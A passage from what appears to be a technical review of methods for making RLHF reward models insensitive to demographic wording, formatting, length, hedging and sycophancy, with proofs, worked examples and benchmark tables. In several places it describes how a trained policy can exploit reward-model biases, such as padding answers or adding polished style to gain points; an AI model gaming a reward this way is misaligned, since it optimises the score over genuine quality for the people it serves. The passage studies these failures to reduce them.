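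To remove this dependence on the prompt, Demir and colleagues wrote a program, $\tau$, that swaps demographic words in an answer, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", or "black" and "white". It makes all the replacements in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". Pronouns need extra rules based on the neighbouring words, because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his". The reverse swap selects the same rule, so applying the program twice restores the original text ($\tau(\tau(y))=y$). The program leaves quotations, code and phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged.

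The averaged score is

$$s(x,y)=\tfrac12\big[r(x,y)+r(x',\tau(y))\big].$$

To prove that it is invariant, swap the demographic words in both the prompt and the answer. The counterpart of $x'$ is $x$, so

$$s(x',\tau(y))=\tfrac12\big[r(x',\tau(y))+r(x,\tau(\tau(y)))\big]=\tfrac12\big[r(x',\tau(y))+r(x,y)\big]=s(x,y).$$

This holds for every answer and any reward model, trained or not, because it requires only that making the same swap twice restores the original answer. If a language model rewrote the answers instead, the scores would usually still differ, as the earlier examples of double rewriting showed.

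The proof holds even if the swapped text doesn't make sense. The swapping program leaves names unchanged and also changes words about people other than the one in the prompt, so the second term in the average may be the score of an odd sentence. The average is still invariant, but it may be a worse measure of quality.

### Why the trained policy was not invariant

Demir and colleagues then trained policies on prompts where race or gender should make no difference. They first fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 conversations with no references to people, to keep its initial bias low. Next they trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt, here 16, and compares their rewards. They trained one policy on the ordinary reward and each of the others on one of four objectives meant to make the treatment of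 the two prompts more equal.

| Objective | Change to ordinary training | Typical faults in the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises different next-token probabilities under the two prompts | Short demographic phrases inserted into similar answers |
| Reward Symmetrization | Uses the averaged score $s$ as the reward | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment on race or gender |
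| Reward Expectation Matching | Penalises a difference between the average rewards for the two prompts | Advice framed around identity for one group, and differences in substance |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Swaps the words in one set of answers and compares average rewards under the same prompt | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Only Reward Symmetrization uses an exactly invariant reward. Reward Expectation Matching has a weakness that follows from the gaps measured above. If the policy gave equally good answers to both prompts, their average rewards could still differ by 0.24 points, and the penalty would push the policy to correct a difference that isn't there. The transformed version avoids this by minimising

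$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r(x',y')]-\mathbb E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is an answer to $x$ and $y'$ an answer to $x'$. Each bracket compares scores under one prompt, so any constant attached to that prompt cancels.

Training with the ordinary reward made the policy more helpful, but it treated the groups less equally. Three language-model judges gave this policy the lowest marks for consistent substance, tone and assumed ability, and for avoiding unrequested comments. All four alternatives earned a similar reward on prompts that mention no one, and the judges gave Transformed Reward Expectation Matching the highest marks. But every objective left the policy less invariant than it had been before reinforcement learning.

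An invariant reward was not enough because it does not control which high-scoring answers the policy chooses. Demir and colleagues give the example of an answer that scores 10 under its own prompt and 2 after the swap. Its average is 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 both times. Averaging lowers the score of an answer that suits only one group, but it doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores.

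The reward is still invariant in this example, since the swapped version of the first answer also scores 6 under the other prompt. But nothing in the training makes the policy give that version to the other person, so it could give one person a detailed plan and the other a pep talk, each scoring 6.

In theory, the penalty for drifting from the reference model could settle the choice. The policy that maximises the usual objective is

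$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model answers $x'$ with $\tau(y)$ exactly as often as it answers $x$ with $y$, the swap changes neither factor, so the best policy is invariant too. In practice, the reference model is not perfectly symmetric, and training for a limited number of steps may not reach the best policy.

Demir and colleagues suggest that the paragraphs of demographic comment score well under both prompts, in which case averaging would not discourage them. The judges' marks also measure more than invariance. The judges saw one answer at a time and marked down any unrequested comment, so a policy that added matching paragraphs for men and women could be perfectly invariant and still lose marks.

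### When the answer should change

Race and gender are sometimes relevant to the answer. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts and had a language model sort them according to a policy developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs the two answers should be equivalent, and in 466 they can reasonably be equivalent or different. In the other 379, about 15%, a correct answer depends on the demographic information, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers and questions about health risks that differ between groups.

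The averaged score would do harm in those 379 cases. Suppose a correct list of female filmmakers scores 6. The swap changes "female" to "male" in the prompt but keeps the names, so the second score is for a list of women offered as men, say −2. The average is 2, so a vague answer that scores 3 under both prompts would beat the correct list.

Demir and colleagues therefore also tested applying Reward Symmetrization or Transformed Reward Expectation Matching only to the pairs that should get equivalent answers, with the ordinary reward elsewhere. The judges' marks on the dependent prompts stayed close to their starting level, but fell when the ordinary reward was used throughout. The results on multiple-choice questions were less favourable. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching did worse than ordinary training on questions that call for different treatment. On a test of yes-or-no decisions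 about people, the final gap between groups was as large as with the ordinary reward.

### Removing style before scoring

A simpler method for formatting is canonicalization, such as deleting all markdown before scoring. *SteerRM* (2026) defines a reward model's formatting gap as the difference between its scores for a markdown answer and a plain answer with the same content. Deleting the markdown makes this gap zero if the text that remains is identical to the plain answer.

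The rules have to be precise, because the guarantee also applies to answers that the program makes identical by mistake. A program that deletes every asterisk turns "2*3" into "23", so the reward model must give both the same score. Deleting a table's layout can likewise remove the information about which number belongs to which row.

Deleting markup also leaves other stylistic patterns in place. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) removed markdown and mathematical markup from the answers of several language models and looked at each model's most characteristic patterns. Nine of the top ten patterns for Qwen-3-8B were unchanged. Answers from other models kept their step headings and phrases such as "The final answer is". A reward model that gives higher scores to answers with these patterns could still do so after the program deletes the markup.

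A language model could rewrite answers more thoroughly, but the result would depend on which model is used. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three language models rewrote personal stories, and some changed the style substantially more than others. Instructions to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only about a third.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how rewriting text into a single style affects decisions, though it studied systems that choose remedies for consumer complaints, not reward models. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 ways to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote 500 of these sets in one plain, polite style before they went to a decision system.

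When GPT-4o-mini also made the decisions, the gap between college-educated and high-school styles fell by 94%, and the gap between higher and lower social class fell by 87%. But in a second system, Jev, the gaps that had favoured older and college-educated styles reversed and were nearly as large in the other direction. Jev's decisions on different versions of the same complaint became no more consistent, and any improvement in GPT-4o-mini's consistency was too small to establish.

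One reason is that the rewriter did not reduce the versions of a complaint to a single standard form. Exact canonicalization would have made all 36 versions identical, but only 799 of the 55,800 rewritten texts duplicated another across the whole experiment, which also tried two other standard styles. The vocabulary of the rewritten texts still reflected the type of writer the original suggested, though less strongly than before.

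Even perfect canonicalization would remove only the errors that style causes. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade high-school students' mathematics. They then rewrote 72 solutions whose grades were at least two points from the experts' grades, standardizing the style but keeping the reasoning. In 88.9% of cases, the new grade was still at least two points off. The other 11.1% may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because some extreme errors would probably shrink if the model graded the original solution again.

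Mao and colleagues examined large grading errors by Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models, and found that the most common problem was undeserved partial credit after a calculation mistake. A rewrite that preserves the student's reasoning also preserves that mistake, so the grader still has to detect it.

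## Penalties and edits to the reward model's internal representation

Nobody has a program that changes only an answer's length, or only how much it flatters the user, so developers can't use exact averaging for these attributes. Many methods instead try to keep the attribute out of the hidden state that the reward model uses to compute its score. Some add a penalty during training and others edit the finished model, but none guarantees that a text and its rewrite get equal scores.

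### Matching distributions across lengths

Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and answer as they would have been if an attribute such as length had the value $z$. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward model *counterfactually invariant* if $r(T(z))=r(T(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. Training for this directly would require rewritten answers, which they consider too hard to obtain for an attribute like length, so they train for a consequence of invariance instead. They argue that if length has no effect on scores, short and long answers should have the same distribution of scores.

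Their method sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between two distributions is the largest squared difference in a function's average between the two, over a class of smooth functions. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

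The penalty can be zero even when every answer's score depends on its length, because it never compares an answer with its own rewrite. Suppose type A answers score 0 when short and 1 when long, while type B answers do the reverse. If both types are equally common at each length, half of the short answers score 0 and half score 1, and the same is true of the long ones. The penalty is then zero, but a policy could gain a full point by padding short type A answers.

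Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on the hidden state, although their final loss applies it to the score. Matching the distributions of hidden states is stricter, because it also matches the distributions of any score computed from them. But the hidden states of A and B could still be swapped in the same way.

Equal distributions aren't sufficient for invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also aren't always necessary, though Wang and colleagues say they are. Suppose careful writers tend to write more, so that 70% of the long answers in a dataset are correct but only 50% of the short ones. A model that gives one point for correctness and ignores length is invariant to padding, yet its average score is 0.7 for long answers and 0.5 for short ones. The penalty would push this model to deduct points for length or give correctness less weight. The method's causal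 diagram excludes this case by assuming that content unaffected by length is also statistically independent of length.

A second version of the method, which Wang and colleagues call conditional, compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. This should reduce the problem because the labels already account for some of the difference in quality.

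To test both versions, they planted a bias in a small dataset of questions in which the user hesitantly suggests the correct answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the penalty and 19.8% with its conditional version. This measure is lenient because it doesn't count a prompt if 49 of its 50 answers contain the phrase. Since the user's suggestion was correct, the test measures a habit of wording rather than agreement with false claims.

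Another experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon in which every positive training example mentioned a particular concept, such as food. In all nine cases, both versions of the penalty reduced the policy's tendency to associate the concept with one sentiment. On Yelp reviews that mention price, the conditional version cut the bias score from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On IMDB reviews that mention music, it cut the bias score from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. A classifier that guesses at random also has no bias, so some of the drop in bias on the IMDB reviews may reflect lost accuracy. On the same reviews, the unconditional version cut the bias score only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%.

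### Separate parts for quality and style

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts two linear layers, or heads, on top of the language model, one for content quality and one for length. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

Let $w_Q$ and $w_L$ be the weights of the quality and length heads, which score a hidden state $h$ as $w_Q\cdot h$ and $w_L\cdot h$. If padding changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the quality score changes by $w_Q\cdot\Delta h$, whether or not the length head is discarded. The design's invariance to padding therefore depends on the $w_Q$ that training produces.

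Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the hidden state itself. Their model, CausalRM, converts $h$ into a "causal" vector $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" vector $z^{nc}$ of 512. Four components then shape what each vector contains:

- A linear reward head scores the answer from $z^c$ alone.
- A decoder tries to reconstruct $h$ from both vectors, which discourages them from losing information.
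- An adversary tries to predict the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.
- Two information penalties draw the vectors towards random noise, so that each carries only what is worth the cost.

The reward head can't read $z^{nc}$, which looks like an architectural guarantee. But the finished model uses the mean of $z^c$, which is a linear function of the hidden state, $Ah+a$. If $g$ holds the weights of the reward head, the score is

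$$g\cdot(Ah+a)=(A^\top g)\cdot h+g\cdot a.$$

This is an ordinary linear reward head with weights $A^\top g$, plus a constant. CausalRM therefore computes its final score the same way a standard reward model does, and any invariance has to come from the learned weights.

The training objective doesn't clearly favour the right weights. A spurious attribute, by definition, predicts the preference label in the data. The adversary penalises the non-causal vector $z^{nc}$ for carrying anything that predicts the label, so it pushes such an attribute out. The decoder still needs the information, so $z^c$ has to carry it. Only the information penalty on $z^c$ counters this, and it applies to useful and spurious features alike. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the causal part under certain conditions on the data, but they acknowledge that doing so from ordinary preference data remains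 an open problem in general.

Their results are better than one would expect from this argument. They planted the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then tested reward models on pairs where the prefix was no longer informative. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM, which scored 70.6%. ODIN and the MMD penalty reached 66.7% and 67.1%. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing both information penalties lowered it by 24.6. The penalties therefore seem to matter most, though it isn't clear why they suppress a prefix that predicts the label so well.

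For length, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the normalised scores in each group. They report the standard deviation of these averages:

| Reward model | Variation across length groups |
|---|---|
| CausalRM | 0.03 |
| MMD penalty | 0.09 |
| ODIN | 0.12 |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 0.13 |
| One compressed vector instead of two | 0.14 |

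CausalRM's averages vary least between groups, but the test has the same weakness as the MMD penalty, because answers A and B from the earlier example would also give identical averages. The groups also contain different problems, and training leaves an arbitrary constant $c(x)$ in the scores for each prompt, so the averages can differ between groups even if length has no effect, or agree even if it does. Comparing each solution's score with that of a padded copy would avoid both difficulties.

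CausalRM also improved accuracy on mathematics pairs, from 67.9% to 70.1% for sources used in training and from 83.0% to 85.6% for other sources. It added only about 5% to training time. These results are good reasons to use it, but they don't show invariance.

### PRISM: from an invariant kernel to a correlation penalty

Ye and colleagues' PRISM (unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name) makes the most explicit use of group theory. It treats each response as what a person intended, altered by "shortcut operations" such as lengthening or a change of tone. These operations supposedly form a compact and unitary group $G$ that acts on responses, which the theory represents as points on a high-dimensional sphere.

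Let $\kappa$ be an ordinary kernel that compares two responses. Ye and colleagues define an invariant kernel by averaging over all versions of both responses:

$$\mathcal K(y_w,y_l\mid x)=\int_G\int_G\kappa(gy_w,g'y_l\mid x)\,d\mu(g)\,d\mu(g').$$

The *Haar measure* $\mu$ is the uniform probability distribution over the group. Replacing either response by another member of its orbit only rearranges the average, so $\mathcal K$ stays the same. If lengthening belonged to $G$, this kernel would not depend on length.

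**Whether the premise holds.** "Unitary" means that the transformations preserve distances, as rotations do. Shortening can't do this if it turns two different solutions into the same sentence, because the distance between them falls to zero. "Compact" implies that repeating any transformation often enough brings a response arbitrarily close to the original. Lengthening doesn't fit this, because repeating it only makes the answer longer.

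Tone is a more plausible candidate if it has only two settings. Switching the tone and leaving the text alone then form a compact group, as long as switching twice restores the original text. The swap of demographic words in the previous section meets this condition, but the sentiment rewrites that Reber and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o often did not. A tone scale from 0 to 10 fails for a different reason, because a response already at 10 cannot be raised by one.

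**What PRISM trains with.** The theory approximates $\mathcal K$ by applying randomly sampled group elements to random reference points. The training procedure applies no transformations at all. It extracts a number $\Phi_j$ for each shortcut from every response: the character count, the variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. It then computes

$$\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right),\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=1,$$

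where $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls as the feature values move apart.

The two kernels do opposite things. The theoretical kernel ignores the shortcuts and responds to everything else, whereas $\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}$ responds only to the extracted features. If the only feature is length and the responses differ by one width $\omega$, the trained kernel falls from 1 to 0.37. The theoretical kernel would not change. The invariance proof therefore doesn't carry over to the kernel in the training loss, which is

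$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\operatorname{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

with the first term averaged over pairs and the correlations computed within each batch. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, rise from 0.01 to 0.1 during training and then fall to 0.06.

The similarity term slightly raises the target margin when two responses have similar features. At these weights, it increases a pair's influence on training by at most about 10%. But pairs with matching styles don't directly affect a style bonus, so the term leaves the 0.44-point bonus from the earlier markdown example almost unchanged, at no more than 0.45.

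The correlation penalty has a larger effect. Take the mixed pairs from that example, with quality scores of ½ for the good answer and −½ for the bad one. The bonus that minimises the loss, leaving out the similarity term, depends on $\lambda_2$:

| Weight of the correlation penalty | Best markdown bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.15 | 0 |
| Very large | −0.31 |

PRISM's final weight would halve the bonus. A much larger weight would turn it into a penalty on markdown, because good answers have markdown more often in these data. Even a model that ignores markdown has scores that correlate with it at 0.31, and only penalising markdown would bring that correlation to zero. The MMD penalty has the same problem when correct answers tend to be longer. The right weight depends on the dataset and can't be determined from the correlation alone.

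Helpfulness is a strange feature to include. If the correlation penalty covers every feature on the list, as the formula implies, it discourages the reward model from giving higher scores to answers that GPT-4o rates as more helpful.

Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on PRISM's error, but the proof assumes that the reward function belongs to the class of functions that $\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}$ generates. With the kernel used in training, every function in that class depends on the response only through the extracted features, so the class excludes a language-model reward that reads the text.

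**Benchmark results.** On RewardBench, PRISM averaged 87.8%, against 84.7% for an ordinary reward model from the group that assembled PRISM's training data. RM-Bench is a better test of whether style affects a model's judgments. Besides the Hard split mentioned earlier, it has an Easy split, where the better answer is also the more polished one. A model that ignored style should do about equally well on both splits.

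| Reward model | Average | Easy | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 71.0% | 90.6% | 46.9% | 43.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 84.0% | 53.0% | 31.0 |

PRISM has the best average of the 13 models Ye and colleagues compare, but its accuracy on the Hard split is below 50%, and several other models do better there. Its gap between the two splits is slightly larger than Skywork's. Most of its lead over Skywork comes from mathematics, where it scored 70.8% to Skywork's 60.6%. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PRISM's loss. The reported average is slightly off, since PRISM's scores on the three difficulty levels average 71.3%.

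Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench had near-zero correlations with length, tone and sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. PRISM's training penalises correlations of this kind, so the result confirms that the penalty worked on new data. But PRISM still does far better when the better answer is also the more polished one, so a model can be highly sensitive to style even when its scores have low correlations with a few measured features.

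### Deleting a direction from the hidden state

A developer can also edit a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues remove the component of the hidden state along a direction $p$. They compute $p$ by averaging the final hidden states of examples with an attribute and subtracting the average for examples without it.

If the attribute changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, a reward head with weights $w$ can still respond to any part of $\Delta h$ that the edit doesn't remove. The edit therefore works for every possible $w$ only if it removes all of $\Delta h$, which requires $\Delta h$ to be a multiple of $p$ for every answer.

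A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let $w=(\tfrac12,1)$, and suppose that lengthening changes the hidden states of two answers as follows.

| Answer | $\Delta h$ | Gap before the edit | Gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(2,1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| B | $(2,-1)$ | 0 | −1 |
| Average | $(2,0)$ | 1 | 0 |

The average change points along $p=(1,0)$, so deleting $p$ brings the average gap to zero, as it always does on the matched pairs used to estimate $p$. But A keeps half of its gap, and B, which had none, gains one. Deleting both directions would close both gaps, but it would also leave nothing to score in this two-dimensional example. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so more directions can be deleted before nothing is left, but each extra deletion may remove useful information.

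Fein and colleagues' edit for length bias worked well on the mathematics problems they designed it for. Skywork-Qwen-8B had penalised verbosity. After the edit, it preferred verbose correct answers to wrong ones 81.4% of the time, up from 71.0%, and its accuracy with concise correct answers barely changed, at about 85%. An older DeBERTa model had favoured verbose answers. Its accuracy with them fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy with concise ones, which showed that the model could not judge the mathematics.

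On the broader RewardBench 2 test, removing the length direction cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. The increase may be appropriate for a model that had penalised verbose correct answers, but it shows that deleting a "length direction" doesn't make the score independent of length. For a best-of-64 test on general questions, Fein and colleagues estimated a new direction from similar questions instead of reusing the one from mathematics, because the best direction depends on the data.

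Fein and colleagues' test of hedging comes close to measuring an invariance gap, since it compares the same answer with and without a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". On wrong answers to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scored the hedged version higher 2.9% of the time before the edit and 82.9% afterwards. The researchers count this as an improvement because they want wrong answers to score higher when hedged. But the edit can't have removed all information about hedging, or the two versions would have received equal scores.

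Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Deleting the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had apparently been using those directions to represent its own certainty.

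**Agreement with the user.** The results for sycophancy vary even more. The first column of numbers below covers questions the reward model answers correctly without a suggestion, and the second covers questions it gets wrong. Each cell shows the rate before and after the edit.

| Reward model and test | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
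| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first three rows, the edit made the reward model less likely to follow any suggestion, including helpful ones. In the last row, the model followed wrong suggestions more often and right ones much less often. If the edited direction represented only agreement, the edit would have moved both columns the same way. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the hidden state, so no single deletion can separate them.

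The edits for simpler attributes reduce general accuracy only slightly. Across the five models, removing the length direction lowered the RewardBench 2 average from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues edit the network at many points instead of only at the end. Their method, CIRM, targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words that an answer takes from the prompt. They correlate each neuron's activation (a single number in the network's intermediate calculations) with each attribute over 500 validation examples. They then fix the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median values whenever the model scores an answer.

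They justify this with the idea of a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of one variable on another while an intermediate variable stays fixed. Write the score as $F(y,m(y))$, where $m(y)$ contains the selected neurons' activations and $F$ covers every other route from the text to the score. Fixing $m$ at $m^*$ leaves an invariance gap of

$$F(gy,m^*)-F(y,m^*).$$

The gap is zero only if the attribute has no influence through the other neurons. The model needs those neurons to evaluate the text's content, and they may also respond to length or bold type. Choosing neurons by correlation is also imperfect, since a neuron's activation can track length without affecting the score.

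In the autumn leaves example, CIRM reversed the ranking by lowering the false answer's score to −3.1250 and the correct answer's to −3.0625. The benchmark results are less impressive. Shinoda and colleagues applied CIRM to two reward models and compared it with a simpler correction, which estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that trend. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, with differences calculated before rounding.

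| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 41.0 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 38.6 |
| GRM, length trend removed | 69.5% | 67.0% | 2.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.9 |
| FsfairX, length trend removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20.4 |

CIRM slightly reduced GRM's dependence on style and slightly increased FsfairX's. Subtracting the length trend almost eliminated GRM's dependence on style and raised its overall accuracy from 68.0% to 68.9%. For FsfairX, it overcorrected, producing a strong preference for plainer answers. Shinoda and colleagues count CIRM's stable accuracy on the Easy split as an advantage, but this stability is expected of a model that keeps nearly all of its preference for polished answers, because that preference helps on the Easy split.

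The size of the edit may explain the difference between the two models. A search on the validation examples selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM, or 1.7% of the total, but only 1,900 in FsfairX, or less than 0.1%. When FsfairX ranked answers to create new preference data, it favoured the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs before the edit and 63.4% after. For GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

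Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained on GRM's edited rankings, compared with 37.5% when trained on the original rankings, although the average length of its answers hardly changed. The edit can therefore be useful in practice even though most of the measured preference for polished answers remains.

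## Comparisons between methods and effects on trained policies

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single method, each with its own base model and data. A few studies compared different kinds of methods, and some also trained policies. Augmentation, penalties and edits all improved policies in these studies, but the methods can't be ranked fairly because the models and training data differed.

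### Policies trained on competing rewards

Liu and colleagues compared RRM, which adds answers from other prompts to the training data, with ODIN, which uses a separate output for length. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best and the worst. The policy learned to favour the best answer through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection with RRM and the ordinary reward model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2 and answer lengths in characters.

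| Reward model | Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

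ODIN's policy wrote the shortest answers, but its plain win rate was lower than the ordinary policy's. RRM's policy did best on both win rates. On MT-Bench conversations, ODIN's policy scored 8.39 out of 10, slightly higher than RRM's 8.31, while the ordinary policy scored 7.27.

Selecting from 64 candidates instead of 8 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15.1 points with RRM and by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model. Some of RRM's advantage may come from its much larger training set.

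Ye and colleagues compared PRISM, which includes a correlation penalty, with the ordinary, RRM and ODIN rewards. They used DPO and best-of-8 selection with Gemma-9B policies, and report higher win rates for PRISM, with answers of moderate length. This doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because PRISM's training also uses GPT-4o's ratings of each answer, which RRM and ODIN don't have. In the reward-model tests, the base models also differ: PRISM starts from Llama-3 8B and RRM from Gemma-2-9b-it. They give no error bars.

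Policies with different answer lengths are hard to compare with a single win rate. *ODIN* (2024) compares them across a range of lengths and reports that policies trained with ODIN could outperform those trained with the ordinary reward at every length.

The optimiser and the stopping point also affect the trained policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two policies on the same reward model, one with GRPO and one with DPPO. Between steps 150 and 450, DPPO's reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0. At step 150, the two policies' length-controlled win rates differed by 3.9 points and their plain win rates by 7.7. A comparison of reward models therefore has to use one optimiser and test several checkpoints.

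### Changing the weight of each training pair

*Patterning in Practice* takes a different approach to the training data. It adds no rewrites and discards no pairs, but makes some pairs count more than others. An ordinary reward model is trained first. The method then estimates how giving more weight to training pair $j$ would change the loss on benchmark split $i$:

$$\chi_{ij}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i(w),\;\ell_j(w)-L(w)\big).$$

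Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many settings of the weights $w$ close to the trained ones. If the settings that fit a pair unusually well also do well on RM-Bench's Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The method solves for pair weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then trains a new model with them.

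The earlier markdown example shows why reweighting can work. The preferred answer had the markdown in 65.5% of the mixed pairs. Giving each of the other mixed pairs a weight of about 1.9 balances the data and brings the bonus to zero, as adding reversed copies does. But reweighting can't supply combinations that the data lack, such as a rejected answer with a style that only preferred answers have.

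The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Skywork preference data, with five random seeds. One version set targets for the three difficulty splits, and another set fifteen targets, one for each split in each of five subject areas.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
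| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) on RM-Bench's Hard split and fell by 14.0 on its Easy split. The gap between the splits shrank from 45.2 points to 17.0, so the model relied much less on style but did not become invariant to it. Accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent test because the targets come from RM-Bench.

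The three-target version also did much worse on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang, Donoway and Murfet could trace most of the damage to a small class of pairs. They confirmed this with an ablation and used the finding to design the fifteen-target version. Editing a hidden state gives researchers no such list of examples to inspect. The same weights also worked for the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, and partly worked for Llama 3.1 8B.

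The paper compares its result with SteerRM, which edits a trained reward model using a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks hidden states into separate features). SteerRM's best gain on the Hard split is 13.2 points, using features identified from RM-Bench samples. The paper's gain is one point higher, a difference smaller than the standard error, and the SteerRM experiments did not include a Gemma 2 9B reward model. SteerRM's main setup loses 5.5 points on Easy and gains 10.3 on Hard, almost the same as the fifteen-target version, which loses 5.6 and gains 10.2.

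### Editing compared with retraining

BiasReducer, by a different team of Liu and colleagues, allows a better-controlled comparison because it starts from the same five reward models as two augmentation methods. It changes only the weights $w$ of the final linear layer.

First, a sparse autoencoder learns one coordinate $z_a$ for each of seven attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites show the autoencoder what each coordinate should represent. BiasReducer then finds the direction $C_a$ in which the hidden state $h$ varies with the attribute, and removes part of the reward's dependence on it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the edit is

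$$C_a=\operatorname{Cov}(h,z_a),\qquad w_a=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

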